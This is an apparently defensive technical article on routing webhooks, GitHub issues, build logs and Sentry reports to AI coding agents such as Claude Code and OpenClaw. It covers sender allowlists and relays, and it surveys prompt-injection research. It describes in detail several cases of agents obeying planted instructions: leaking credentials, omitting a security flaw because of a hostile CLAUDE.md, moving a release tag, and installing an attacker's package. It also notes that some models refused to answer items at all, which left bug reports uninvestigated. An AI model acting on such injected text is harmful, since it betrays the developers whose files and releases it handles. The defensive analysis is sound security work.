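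The developers fixed this by deleting the second line of the check. A Telegram adapter test that had required OpenClaw to accept a message from a listed username now requires OpenClaw to block it. The change would have locked out everyone whose list contained usernames, so the developers added a repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, which looks up the numeric ID for each username through Telegram and writes it into the configuration.

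The repair command can only look up who holds a username today. If `@alice` has already changed hands, it may replace the name with the stranger's number and make the mistake permanent. Checking the result against a number Alice supplied herself can catch this error. OpenClaw's *Telegram access control* suggests that users find their own number by messaging the OpenClaw bot while it uses pairing. The bot shows the number in its reply, so users don't need a third party's bot.

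The current Telegram adapter accepts only numeric entries in its allowlist for private messages and ignores non-numeric entries in its list for groups. By default it uses pairing, so the agent doesn't see an unknown person's messages until the owner approves that person.

#### Empty lists

Software can treat an empty sender list as blocking everyone or as allowing everyone. OSV's *CVE-2026-22170* (2026) reports that, before version 2026.2.22, an empty sender list in the BlueBubbles plugin made both the pairing and the allowlist settings ineffective, so anyone could send the agent direct messages. The Twitch plugin had a related fault. Its documentation described the list of user IDs as a strict limit, but any Twitch user who mentioned the bot could reach the agent unless the operator had also set up a list of permitted roles.

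Telegram's adapter now does the opposite and blocks all private messages if the user chooses the allowlist policy but leaves the list empty. OpenClaw also reports this configuration as invalid. But an empty list still means different things in different parts of OpenClaw. For example, if the list of agents that may message each other is empty, any two agents can do so.

#### What a place on the list allows

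Letting someone message an OpenClaw bot privately used to give them more access than the owner might expect. In the iMessage adapter, someone the owner had approved for private chats could also pass the check for groups. In Slack, if the owner had opened private messages to everyone, anyone who could message the bot could also run its privileged commands. In Telegram, approval for private messages has not counted in groups since OpenClaw version 2026.2.25.

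If the installation has no owner yet, the first person whose pairing the user approves also becomes the owner, who can use owner-only commands and approve the agent's shell commands. The user should pair their own account first, because a colleague paired first would get the same power over the laptop as the colleague on Claude Code's approval relay.

According to its documentation, OpenClaw is designed for one trusted operator per gateway and doesn't securely separate hostile users who share one. The operator can give each Telegram sender different tools, which limits what a less trusted person can have the agent do. For people who might attack each other, the documentation recommends separate gateways and credentials, and ideally separate machines.

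### OpenClaw's general webhook endpoint

The adapters cover particular platforms. For everything else, such as the failed build, the gateway has a general endpoint, which OpenClaw's *Inbound webhooks* describes. It is off by default. Once the user turns it on, a service can post to three kinds of address:

- `/hooks/agent` gives the agent a message to work on.
- `/hooks/wake` adds a short notification to the agent's main session.
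- `/hooks/<name>` follows a rule the user has written, which turns the request into one of the other two actions or ignores it.

#### The shared token

Every request must include a token in a header. The endpoint rejects any request with a token in its address, even if the header also contains a valid one. This discourages senders from putting secrets in the address, the practice that makes the BlueBubbles password easy to leak. The token should be different from the gateway's own password or token, which gives far more access than a webhook needs. If they are the same, OpenClaw only prints a warning at startup, but its security audit command reports the problem as critical.

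The endpoint refuses further guesses from a client after 20 wrong tokens within a minute. This limit also applies to loopback connections, which were exempt in the ClawJacked attack. At 20 guesses a minute, trying 10,000 common passwords would take over eight hours, and a long random token wouldn't be among them.

According to OpenClaw, the token grants access but doesn't identify the sender. All services share one token, so the gateway can't tell whether a request came from the build system or from someone who got the token through a leak in a customer-support tool. If the token leaks, the user has to replace it in every service at once.

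GitHub can't call this endpoint directly, because its webhooks have no setting for a custom token header. The developer would need a small receiver, like the one described for Claude Code, to check GitHub's signature and then post to `/hooks/agent` with the token. The tunnel should lead to this receiver, not to the gateway's port.

The receiver between GitHub and OpenClaw should also pass on only the few fields the agent needs, because GitHub's webhook bodies can reach 25 MB and OpenClaw's endpoint normally accepts up to 256 KiB. It should reply to GitHub before contacting OpenClaw, because GitHub waits only 10 seconds for a reply and the endpoint can take up to 15 seconds to accept a task.

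A sender can add an `Idempotency-Key` header so that OpenClaw can detect a retry and avoid running the same task twice. This doesn't protect against replays by an attacker, because anyone with the token can choose a new key, and OpenClaw discards old keys five minutes after the task ends or as soon as the gateway restarts.

#### Limits on choosing a session

By default, each request to `/hooks/agent` starts a fresh session, whereas Claude Code's channels deliver events into a conversation already under way. An attacker whose message arrives in a fresh session can't use what the user and the agent have been discussing.

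Earlier versions of OpenClaw let the caller name the session. According to GitLab, anyone with the token could place a message in a conversation of their choice. For example, if the user had just asked the agent to prepare a release, a planted "go ahead and publish it" would have made sense in that session. Callers can now name a session only if the user turns on `allowRequestSessionKey`, and the user can restrict the permitted names to certain prefixes.

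At first, that setting didn't cover rules that build the session's name from the contents of the request. Users can write such rules, and the built-in rule for Gmail does this with each email's ID. GitLab's *GHSA-2xcp-x87w-q377* (2026) reports that these rules worked even with `allowRequestSessionKey` off, so a sender who controlled the right field could influence which session received the message. According to the advisory, the flaw is of medium severity and doesn't by itself let anyone run commands. These rules now need the same permission as a caller who names a session directly.

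A fresh session separates only the conversations. The agent has the same tools and files, so an attacker can still send a message instructing it to read a configuration file. Even the conversations aren't fully separated, because OpenClaw can notify the agent's main session when the task is done, and that notification might repeat something from the hostile message. The caller can prevent this by setting `deliver` to false or naming a chat as the destination, but failed tasks still produce a notification.

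#### The wrapper around untrusted text

OpenClaw wraps the text of an agent task in markers that label it as untrusted external content. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes a second step, which is to remove, before the text reaches the model, common special strings that separate the parts of a conversation. This matters mostly to people who run their own models. Some software that runs models recognises these strings even inside ordinary text, so an attacker could include one to make the rest of the message look like a system instruction.

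As with Claude Code's `channel` tag, the model may follow the marked text anyway. OpenClaw recommends using a strong model and cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks, in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so agents may have carried out harmful actions more often than these rates show. Newer models may do better.

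A 0.5% success rate is not very low when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a message that fails once may always fail. The same documentation reports success rates above 80% against the best published defences when attackers adapt to them.

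OpenClaw doesn't wrap text sent to `/hooks/wake`. It treats the text as a trusted notification and adds it to the agent's main session, alongside the user's conversation. The developer could safely use this endpoint for a fixed sentence such as "the build failed", but adding the branch name or commit message would be a mistake because an outside contributor can choose both.

The wrapper can also be turned off with `allowUnsafeExternalContent`, which OpenClaw says to use only for short debugging sessions. Some text has also reached the model without going through the wrapper. For example, with the Slack integration on, older versions could include a channel's topic in the system prompt. Anyone who could edit the topic could then put instructions in the part of the prompt the agent is supposed to trust most, without sending a message that the sender allowlist would have checked.

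OpenClaw recommends using a separate reader agent for untrusted material, one that has no dangerous tools and passes a summary to the main agent. A hostile message could still influence the summary, so the main agent shouldn't treat the summary as an instruction from the user. The user also has to restrict which agents the reader can contact. Messaging between agents is on by default, and if the reader can message any agent, a successful injection can make it pass the attacker's request to one with shell access.

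## GitHub issues and error reports that carry instructions to agents

Even a receiver with none of OpenClaw's flaws accepts hostile text if GitHub delivers it. Suppose the developer sets the webhook to send new issues, so that the agent can start on bug reports overnight. (An issue is a post on a project's GitHub page, usually a bug report or a request.) A stranger opens an issue that describes a plausible bug and asks whoever investigates it to run a diagnostic script from the stranger's website. GitHub puts the text in a webhook, signs it and sends it through the tunnel. The receiver recomputes the HMAC, finds a match and passes the text to the agent.

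The request passed every check because signature checks and address allowlists verify only that GitHub sent it. To learn anything about the stranger who wrote the text, the receiver has to look at the request's individual fields.

### Fields that outsiders can write

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, list the parts of GitHub's event data that outsiders can influence. They include comments, branch names, commit messages, and the titles and bodies of issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). For the events a developer is most likely to forward, the division looks like this:

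| Event | Text an outsider can write | Values GitHub sets |
|---|---|---|
| `issues` | Title, body | Issue number, `author_association` |
| `issue_comment` | Comment, and the issue's title and body | Comment ID, `author_association` for both |
| `pull_request` | Title, body, branch name | Number, `author_association`, source repository |
| `workflow_run` | Branch name, commit message, commit author's name, run title | Run ID, outcome, source repository |

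The `author_association` field gives the author's relationship to the project, such as `OWNER`, `MEMBER` or `NONE`.

Comment events are easy to get wrong because they include the issue's title and body as well as the comment. If a trusted colleague writes "can someone look at this?" under a stranger's issue, a receiver that checks only the comment's author and then forwards everything passes the stranger's text to the agent.

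A build notice can carry an outsider's text even though GitHub generates it, because an outsider who proposes a change also names the branch and writes the commit message. Branch names can't contain spaces, but a model can still read a sentence with hyphens between the words. The build log, which the webhook doesn't include, can contain anything the outsider's code prints.

### A census of hidden instructions

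In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026), of the security company Radware, measured how often people plant instructions to agents on GitHub. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They added roughly 47.6 million older items and comments from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, for a total of 142.7 million.

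An initial search of one month of data for suspicious phrases left 123 matches after the output of review tools and text by repository owners were removed. Of these, 116 were false alarms. Many of the false alarms came from people discussing or testing prompt injection, and others were ordinary English such as "new instructions".

The main search therefore ignored wording and looked for text that an agent receives but a person can't see on GitHub's page. In issues, pull requests and comments, the detector looked only for HTML comments, markup that GitHub never displays. They remain in the raw text, which most agents read and webhooks contain.

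About 4.9 million items had text of this kind, nearly all of it harmless. Two language models in turn narrowed these down to 13,141. In 7,890 of them, all the hidden text came from the project's own issue or pull request forms, which GitHub copies into each new post. The researchers reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and confirmed that 2,281 contained hidden text aimed at AI agents:

| Purpose | Findings | Example |
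|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent marks a task as taken |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A request to review in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | A notice to leave one section to humans |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | A fake instruction to reveal credentials |

Attacks made up 2% of the findings and appeared in about one in 3.3 million items. Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets and 8 tried to forge an agent's verdict, for example by getting it to declare an issue safe. The other 16 used the agent for other tasks. Eleven of those were bait issues that a single account posted in its own repositories, telling any agent that worked on them to promote the account first.

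The average rate is a poor estimate of any one project's risk. At one attack per 3.3 million issues, a project with 1,000 new issues a year would receive one about every 3,300 years. But the repository of Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, received four of the 43 attacks in under six months. In total, 19 attacks targeted repositories of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic. Nine named the target agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's public workflow files.

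Attackers targeted small projects too. One attack, in a repository with no stars, used instructions addressed to Claude Code by name to try to make it read the project's secrets file and contact an outside server. The developer in the running example faces a similar threat.

Blocking new accounts would have stopped very few of the attacks, since the median attacker's account was 2.8 years old. Closing a hostile issue leaves its text on the page, where an agent searching old issues for similar bugs could still read it. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact.

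#### What the search could not find

The census covers only hidden text, so it would have missed the stranger's issue at the start of this section, where the request for the script is in plain view. Attackers hide text so that maintainers won't notice it, and they have less reason to do so if an agent reads issues overnight with nobody watching. The census therefore leaves out the kind of attack that an unattended receiver is most likely to get.

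The search also did not cover build logs, code or commit messages. It covered comments thinly, because in August 2026 GH Archive held only about 2% of the issue volume that the researchers' own collection recorded. Finding no attacks in comments is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

Nakibly and Babo looked only for HTML comments and argue that they missed little by doing so. They had earlier searched the READMEs of two million repositories for several hiding methods, and 105 of the 107 repositories with confirmed findings used HTML comments. This is limited evidence about how strangers hide text in issues, because a project's maintainers write its README and only four of the 107 repositories contained attacks.

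The models that sorted the findings were also unreliable at identifying attacks. They labelled 1,019 of the items that reached manual review as attacks, but only 32 of those were real. Reviewers found another 11 attacks among items with a milder label, for a total of 43. Nobody reviewed the items that either model discarded, so the true number of hidden attacks is probably higher. However, some of the 43 may be the work of security researchers, because six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran.

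### Replaying the 43 attacks

The census counts attempts, most of which may have failed. To estimate how many could work, Nakibly and Babo gave each attack to five models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model played the kind of agent the attack targeted, such as one that labels new issues. The model could call four mock tools, which recorded its requests without running anything.

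Each model received every item twice, once as raw text and once with the HTML comments removed, for 430 runs in total. GPT-5.6 Terra also judged all the responses, including its own. The researchers manually checked every response it marked as obeying the attack and searched the rest for signs of the attacker's commands.

Only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out any of the attacks. It obeyed eight of the 43 (19%), one of them only in part. These were four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. It obeyed none of the eleven near-identical bait issues, and excluding those raises the rate to eight in 32 (25%).

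None of the attacks succeeded once the HTML comments were removed. The test's design made this almost certain. The researchers had found the attacks by looking in HTML comments, so removing the comments removed the attacks. They also counted an action as obedience only if the model didn't take it in the stripped version. The result confirms that the filter removes what it should, but the test didn't cover instructions in visible text.

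The absence of successful attacks on the other four models is more informative, but still limited. Each model gave one response per item, so the test covered only the first step of any longer attack. Even if the 43 attacks had been independent trials, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Some of the attacks were also crude, and an attacker who could test against a particular model would write better ones.

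The Claude models resisted partly by not answering. Opus returned nothing for 22 of the 43 raw items and Sonnet for 16, and some of these refusals persisted after the hidden text was removed. Not answering protects the developer's files but leaves the bug uninvestigated. A stranger might be able to stop the agent from handling a report just by including text that looks like an attack.

### Attacks in live pipelines

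Tests with simulated tools can't show whether a real system would have had a credential to steal. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) ran its attacks on GitHub Actions, GitHub's real build service. When an event occurs, GitHub Actions starts a temporary machine and runs a workflow, which is a list of steps stored in the repository. Many projects now include an agent in those steps to review pull requests or sort issues.

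For each test, the researchers' software created a new repository, installed a workflow, submitted the hostile text and waited for the agent to finish. It then used GitHub's API to check whether the attack had succeeded, for example by looking for a credential in a public comment. For attacks meant to make a reviewer miss a flaw, a model judged the review and the researchers checked its verdict. Finally, the software deleted the repository.

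They tried eleven attacks on agents built on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agent Cline. All four fell for at least one serious attack with at least one model. The results depended heavily on where the text was:

- **In an issue or pull request description**, six of nine models resisted every attempt to steal data or distort a review.
- **In a configuration file**, seven of the nine obeyed both attacks they received.

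The configuration files included `CLAUDE.md`, where Claude Code looks for a project's standing instructions. The attacker adds such a file to a pull request, the build machine downloads the proposed code, and the agent loads the file as if the project's owner had written it. In one test, the file told the reviewer not to report a type of security flaw that the same pull request contained. Claude left the flaw out of its review, although it had reported it without the file.

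Each test on GitHub gave the same result in all five runs, but the researchers point out that five failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to 43%. The models were also older than those in the replay.

A further test suggests that the software around the model can matter as much as the model itself. The researchers repeated two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other code-hosting sites. A pull request description telling the agent to reveal a credential failed in all five runs on GitHub and GitLab, but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect, but didn't confirm, that the Hugging Face agent didn't separate outside text from its operator's instructions. Developers who write their own receiver can't assume it will resist attacks as well as the best of these three.

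Some attacks run up model charges just by getting the agent to do its normal job at length. A very long pull request description that prompted a long reply cost the repository's owner $1.11, and even a refusal cost $0.32. An unattended webhook receiver has the same problem, since every event it forwards costs money.

#### A failing test that gives orders

One attack that the researchers left out of their results closely resembles the running example. A pull request adds a test whose error message contains commands, presented as steps to follow once the build works again. The test fails, and a workflow passes the raw log to Claude to fix the failure. When the researchers ran this from the repository owner's account, Claude moved the project's release tag to an unreviewed commit in all five runs. Anyone who installed that release would have received the altered code.

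The workflow made this easier because its command instructed Claude to execute any deployment steps in the log. An agent with more careful instructions might have ignored those steps.

When launched from an outsider's GitHub account, the attack failed before any model was involved. The workflow runs only if the build event lists a pull request, and GitHub leaves that field empty when the code comes from a fork (an outsider's own copy of the repository), so the researchers dropped the case. The receiver on the developer's laptop doesn't have this check and would forward a signed notice about a fork's failed build like any other.

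GitHub can require a maintainer's approval before it runs an outsider's build, and an unapproved build produces no log for an agent to read. Once a maintainer approves the build, the outsider's code can print any text to the log.

### How many workflows let outsiders in

Wang, Hou and colleagues studied how often real projects have a flaw they call agentic workflow injection. In this flaw, text that an outsider controls reaches an agent's prompt, then influences what the agent or a later script does with the workflow's permissions.

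The researchers began with 1,033 actions, which are ready-made components that people add to workflows for AI tasks. Only 21 (2%) had a setting that controls who may trigger them. That share somewhat overstates the problem, because 301 of the actions don't use a language model. Anthropic's action, the most popular one for agents, has such a setting and appeared in 5,212 of the 13,392 workflows that the researchers collected. However, a project can configure the setting to admit everyone, as OpenAI did in its Codex repository for the agent that labels issues.

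Wang, Hou and colleagues then wrote a program that traces outside text through a workflow. It found 881 workflows where the text could reach a model and then affect something important. Of those, 362 had an effective check on who could start them. They reviewed the remaining 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, about 3.7% of the full collection. In 429 of the 496, the text came from an issue's title or body.

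"Exploitable" here means that an outsider can use the path. The researchers didn't attack these projects, so the figure doesn't show how many of the models would have followed an attacker's instructions. But project maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the reported cases, which suggests that the paths were real.

In 419 of the 496 cases, the danger came from how the model's answer was used. For instance, a model with no tools suggests labels for an issue, and a script inserts its answer, which an outsider can influence, into a command. A developer could recreate this flaw by letting a script act on a harmless reader model's summary of an issue.

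### Why rare attacks and successful tests are compatible

Nakibly and Babo's census measured how common attacks were in all the text they searched, most of which no agent with useful permissions will ever read. Isbarov and colleagues' live tests measured how often attacks succeeded against exposed workflows they had chosen, using attacks written to suit those workflows. An attack can therefore be extremely rare among GitHub posts and still work every time against a particular agent.

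The people who posted the attacks on GitHub also had less control than the researchers, who ran both the attack and the target agent and could revise an attack until it worked. The live results therefore don't measure how likely a random hostile issue is to succeed, and the census doesn't show that a determined attacker would fail.

A single successful attack can also do a lot of damage, which a count of hostile issues would not show. Wang, Hou and colleagues describe the Clinejection case, in which an attack could start from the text of an issue and use GitHub's build cache to reach the process that publishes Cline's software. An unauthorised version of the Cline command-line tool appeared in February 2026.

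### From a build machine to a developer's session

Most of this evidence comes from agents on temporary machines, and only some of it applies to Claude Code on a laptop. The main weakness does apply, because the model still reads a stranger's text and the developer's request in the same context. Webhooks also deliver the raw text of an issue, so the agent receives HTML comments that the developer can't see on the issue's GitHub page.

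Some attacks depend on details of the build machine. One theft in GitInject read a GitHub token that the download step had left in a configuration file, and a laptop may not store its token there. But the laptop probably has other credentials, which may give access to more than one project.

The configuration-file attack could also reach a laptop, though not through the webhook itself. If the agent downloads an outsider's branch to reproduce a failure, it also downloads the outsider's `CLAUDE.md`. A new session started in that folder could load the file as the project's own instructions.

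Hosted agents also have protections that a home-made receiver lacks. GitHub destroys its Copilot cloud agent's environment after each session and by default blocks connections to unauthorised servers. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, only people with write access to the repository can assign it tasks. On the laptop, files and credentials remain after the session, and a receiver that forwards every new issue lets anyone with a GitHub account assign the agent tasks.

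Precise attacks are harder against a private receiver on the laptop than against a public project's workflow. Attackers can read the workflow files and tailor their text to the agent's tools, but they can't see the receiver's code or its instructions to the model. This advantage is small, because Claude Code's standard tools are public and a plain request to run a command doesn't need much tailoring.

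### False error reports through Sentry

The clearest evidence about developers' own machines involves Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Outsiders can send it reports without an account, because a website that uses Sentry contains a key called a DSN, which visitors' browsers use to report errors. The key is public by design and lets its holder submit reports but not access existing ones.

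Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack that the company named "agentjacking". It works as follows:

1. The attacker copies the key from the website's code.
2. The attacker sends Sentry a made-up error that includes a supposed solution, laid out like Sentry's own advice.
3. The developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors.
4. The agent fetches them from Sentry through an MCP server.
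5. The agent follows the advice and runs the attacker's software package with the developer's permissions.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations it considers exposed. In controlled tests, more than 100 agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, acted on the false errors at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. These are the report's strongest results because they come from agents in real use. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of agents that read a false error and did nothing.

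Tenet's claim that the attack is "invisible to every security control" goes too far. If the agent has to ask before installing a package, the developer can refuse, though a developer who has just asked for a fix might well approve the installation. The attack is still hard to recognise from outside, because the developer or the agent had permission to take each step.

The agent fetched these errors itself instead of receiving them by webhook, but a signed webhook from Sentry would have contained the same advice. A GitHub issue has an author whose account the receiver can check, whereas a browser error comes from an anonymous visitor.

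### Filtering what reaches the agent

#### By author

When the text has an author, the receiver can check `author_association` and forward only what the project's own people write. The field is inside the signed body, so an attacker can't change it without invalidating the signature. In the census, 30 of the 43 attacks came from someone other than the repository's owner. Of these, 29 came from accounts with no association with the project, and one came from an account that no longer exists.

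GitInject found that filtering by author blocked all nine pull request attacks, but notes that all nine came from outsiders, so the filter was almost certain to block them. One of five legitimate review tasks failed with the filter on. The filter would do more harm to a project that depends on bug reports from users, because the agent wouldn't see any of them.

The developer should accept `OWNER`, `MEMBER` and `COLLABORATOR`. `CONTRIBUTOR` is less clear because it can mean a stranger whose spelling correction the project once accepted, but Nakibly and Babo found that GitHub also gives this value to organisation members who keep their membership private. The developer can solve this by keeping a list of those members' account IDs and accepting them too.

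The filter identifies only who posted the text. A trusted colleague may paste a customer's email into an issue, or post text that an agent copied from a web page.

#### By removing hidden markup

GitHub removes HTML comments and other hidden characters from issues before it passes them to the Copilot cloud agent. A receiver can do the same to narrow the gap between what the developer sees and what the agent reads. This would have stopped all 43 attacks in the census.

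The filter misses some text that a person would overlook. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a hostile issue led Copilot to propose code with a backdoor. The testers knew that Copilot wouldn't receive HTML comments, so they looked through GitHub's formatting rules for other ways to hide text. The filter also doesn't remove visible text, including the false advice in the Sentry reports and everything in a build log.

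Removing all hidden text can break a project's own tools, because most of the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found was used by projects to coordinate their agents. They recommend removing hidden text only from what outsiders write. A project that relies on hidden markers should check who posted each one, because anyone who can comment can copy the format. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval or a skipped check, which attackers would have good reason to imitate.

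#### By dropping free text

For build failures, the receiver can discard everything an outsider could have written and compose the message itself. After the signature check, the code could be:

```ts
const event = JSON.parse(body.toString())
const run = event.workflow_run
if (event.action !== 'completed' || run?.conclusion !== 'failure')
  return new Response('ignored')

const fork = run.head_repository?.full_name !== event.repository.full_name
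const text = `Build ${Number(run.id)} failed. Code from a fork: ${fork}`
```

The receiver then sends `text` to the agent in place of the body. The message contains a number and a true-or-false value, so the branch name and commit message never reach the model. The message also shows whether the code came from outside the repository, which matters because build events have no `author_association`. A stricter receiver could ignore forks.

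This works less well for issues. Without the title and body, the agent knows only that somebody has reported something.

#### By passing only an ID

Wang, Hou and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps text written by a stranger out of the prompt that contains the developer's instructions. The agent instead receives it as the result of a tool call, and a model may be less likely to follow instructions that arrive that way.

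If the agent receives only an ID, it still reads the hostile text when it fetches the issue or error report, unless the fetching tool applies its own filters. The agents in the Sentry attack fetched the hostile text themselves and followed its instructions.

Fetching the text later can also bring in a different version. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who posts something harmless, waits until a person or a program has checked it, and changes it before the agent reads it. The text in a webhook is a fixed copy, so an agent given that text reads exactly what the receiver checked. If the receiver passes on only the issue number, the agent fetches the current text, which may have changed since the check.

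The same limit applies to the failed build. The message the receiver writes is safe to read, but the agent has to open the log to find the cause, and an outsider's test may have printed instructions there.

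## Receiving events without opening a public address

GitHub can only send a webhook to a public address, but that address can belong to a relay instead of leading to the laptop. A relay is a hosted service that accepts webhooks publicly and holds them or passes them on to a private receiver. The developer can also do without webhooks and have a local program check GitHub for new events.

### Svix: the laptop collects events from a relay

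Svix's *How to Receive Webhooks in Claude Code Channels* gets a GitHub event into a session as follows:

1. GitHub sends the webhook to an address that Svix hosts.
2. Svix checks GitHub's signature and stores the event.
3. A small channel program on the laptop asks Svix for new events, using an API key.
4. The program passes each event to Claude Code.

The developer enters the signing secret at GitHub and at Svix, so the laptop never has it and a misled agent can't leak it. The agent could still leak the API key, which the guide puts in `.mcp.json`, a file that teams often commit to their repository. The key works for only one polling endpoint, so a thief could probably read the developer's events but not forge any.

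Svix can read every payload. The program doesn't check GitHub's signature itself, so the developer has to trust Svix and everyone with access to the Svix account. An account holder can add a "transformation", a short script that rewrites events before the laptop collects them.

Anyone can post to Svix's address, but Svix checks the signature. The program on the laptop doesn't listen on any port, so a web page also can't attack it by submitting a form to port 8788.

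The program waits two seconds whenever it finds nothing new, so events usually arrive within a couple of seconds. If the laptop is asleep, Svix keeps them until the next poll. The guide says that "nothing gets lost", but its sample program stores its place in the list of events (the "iterator") only in memory, and loses it when Claude Code restarts. According to Svix's *Polling Endpoints*, a program can go through every event since the endpoint was created, so after a restart the agent may receive old build failures again. Saving the iterator to disk would prevent this. Svix also offers a polling address that includes a consumer ID and tracks each consumer's progress.

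Better record-keeping can instead cause the agent to miss events. If the developer forgets to enable the channel, Claude Code discards the events, but the program still moves past them. The same could happen with a newer MCP library. Anthropic warns that one version of Claude Code's MCP client doesn't register channels that use the 28 July 2026 protocol revision.

### Hookdeck: a relay forwards events to a local port

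Hookdeck's command-line client works more like a tunnel. Hookdeck's *Test and Debug Webhooks on Your Localhost* describes the route:

1. The client opens a lasting outward connection to Hookdeck.
2. GitHub sends the webhook to a fixed public address at Hookdeck.
3. Hookdeck records the request and sends it down the connection.
4. The client posts it to a local port, such as 8788.
5. The client returns the receiver's response to Hookdeck, which logs it.

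This setup needs no open port on the router, but Hookdeck's address is public, even though Hookdeck advertises "no tunnels, no exposed ports, no public URLs". Without further checks, anything a stranger posts to that address can reach the receiver.

Wilson's walkthrough, *How to Connect External Webhooks to Claude Code Using Channels and Hookdeck*, sets no secret at GitHub and uses a receiver that accepts any POST request. The receiver also copies every header starting with `X-` into the event's metadata, which gives a stranger a second place to write text for the model. Because the code doesn't specify a listening address, Bun, the program that runs it, accepts connections from the whole local network. Someone on the same café Wi-Fi could post to the session directly, unless the laptop's firewall blocked them.

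Wilson says an open receiver is fine for development because Hookdeck handles authentication, but the walkthrough never turns it on. For anything more exposed, he suggests checking Hookdeck's own signature. That would keep out the café attacker, but by default Hookdeck signs everything it forwards, including unverified requests from strangers.

Hookdeck's *Verify Incoming Webhook Signatures* gives two places to check GitHub's signature:

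- **At Hookdeck.** The developer gives Hookdeck the GitHub secret, and Hookdeck rejects forged requests. The receiver then checks Hookdeck's signature. If the agent leaks the key for that signature, an outsider can't do much with it, because Hookdeck still demands a valid GitHub signature at the public address.
- **On the laptop.** Hookdeck passes on GitHub's headers and the original body, so the receiver can check the signature as it would behind a tunnel. Hookdeck can then read and resend events but can't forge them. However, the agent can probably read the GitHub secret, and anyone who obtains it can post forged events to the public address.

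The choice depends on whether the developer worries more about the relay or the agent. Checking in both places protects against a malicious or compromised relay, but it still leaves the GitHub secret on the laptop.

#### What the relay keeps

According to Hookdeck's *Requests*, the service stores the headers, path, query and body of each request. The developer and anyone else with access to the project can inspect them in a dashboard. Because it stores headers, a relay like this would have kept a copy of the secret during the GitHub bug that put webhook secrets into a header of some deliveries.

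If the client isn't connected when an event arrives, Hookdeck records the event as ignored, with the cause `CLI_DISCONNECTED`. It doesn't deliver the event when the laptop wakes up, but the developer can retry it. For Stripe webhooks, a late retry may fail the receiver's signature check, because Hookdeck resends the original timestamp.

The dashboard also has a "replay" function that works on any stored request, apparently including those Hookdeck rejected as forgeries. Unlike a retry of a rejected request, a replay doesn't check the signature again. A developer who replays a whole night's requests after an outage should therefore leave out the rejected ones, or have the receiver check GitHub's signature.

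Some arguments for relays are out of date. Both vendors' guides say that a free ngrok tunnel gets a new address at every restart, but ngrok now gives free accounts a fixed name. The guides also say that channels require a claude.ai login, but Anthropic now also accepts Console API keys.

### Polling the platform directly

Claude Code's Telegram plugin needs no relay or tunnel because it requests new messages from Telegram. The developer creates a bot by messaging BotFather, Telegram's bot for this purpose, and receives a token. The plugin saves the token in a file on the laptop and uses it to make these requests.

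The plugin doesn't use a webhook, so there is no signing secret. It opens an encrypted connection to Telegram and verifies Telegram's certificate, which confirms that the messages come from Telegram. A stranger can find the bot and message it, but the plugin's sender allowlist keeps those messages from reaching the agent. Telegram can read the messages, as can anyone who steals the bot token. A thief could also pose as the bot and, for example, send the developer a misleading approval request.

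Telegram keeps messages for up to 24 hours if a bot hasn't collected them, so a message sent while the laptop is asleep may still arrive. Anthropic promises delivery only while the session is open.

The plugin accepts chat messages, so it can't receive GitHub's webhook. The developer could forward a build notice from a phone, which is safe but defeats the purpose of an automatic alert. Polling GitHub makes more sense for this event. A small channel program could query GitHub's API once a minute for failed runs and send the agent only the run's number, as the receiver in the previous section does. For a private repository, the program would need an access token, which should only allow it to read build results. The alert would arrive half a minute late on average, which hardly matters for a build that took ten minutes.

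Polling is probably the best arrangement for the running example. It adds no third party and gives strangers no address to post to. Its main drawbacks are that each provider needs its own polling code and that some events, such as an incoming phone call, can't wait for the next poll.

### Private networks and why GitHub can't use them

Tailscale has two commands for sharing a local port. `tailscale serve 8788` makes it available to devices on the user's private network, which Tailscale calls a tailnet. `tailscale funnel 8788` makes it available to everyone on the internet.

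With Serve, the tailnet's access rules control which people and devices can connect. Tailscale also adds headers with the visitor's login name to each request and removes any such headers the visitor sent, so visitors can't impersonate someone else through Serve. The receiver must still listen only on the loopback address, because otherwise someone on the local network could connect to it directly and forge the headers. Other programs on the laptop can forge them even then. Public requests through Funnel have no identity headers because Tailscale can't identify the senders.

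GitHub's webhook servers can't reach a Serve address because they aren't on the tailnet. To join, they would need Tailscale's software and the developer's permission, and a webhook's settings have no option for either. Twilio's *Develop webhooks locally using Tailscale Funnel* gives the same reason for using Funnel: webhooks can call only publicly available services.

Serve works for webhooks from the developer's own machines, such as a build server on the same tailnet. A GitHub build job runs commands the developer chooses, so it can also join the tailnet temporarily and post its result to the laptop. The access rules should limit the job to the port that receives the result, because the job may run code from outside contributors.

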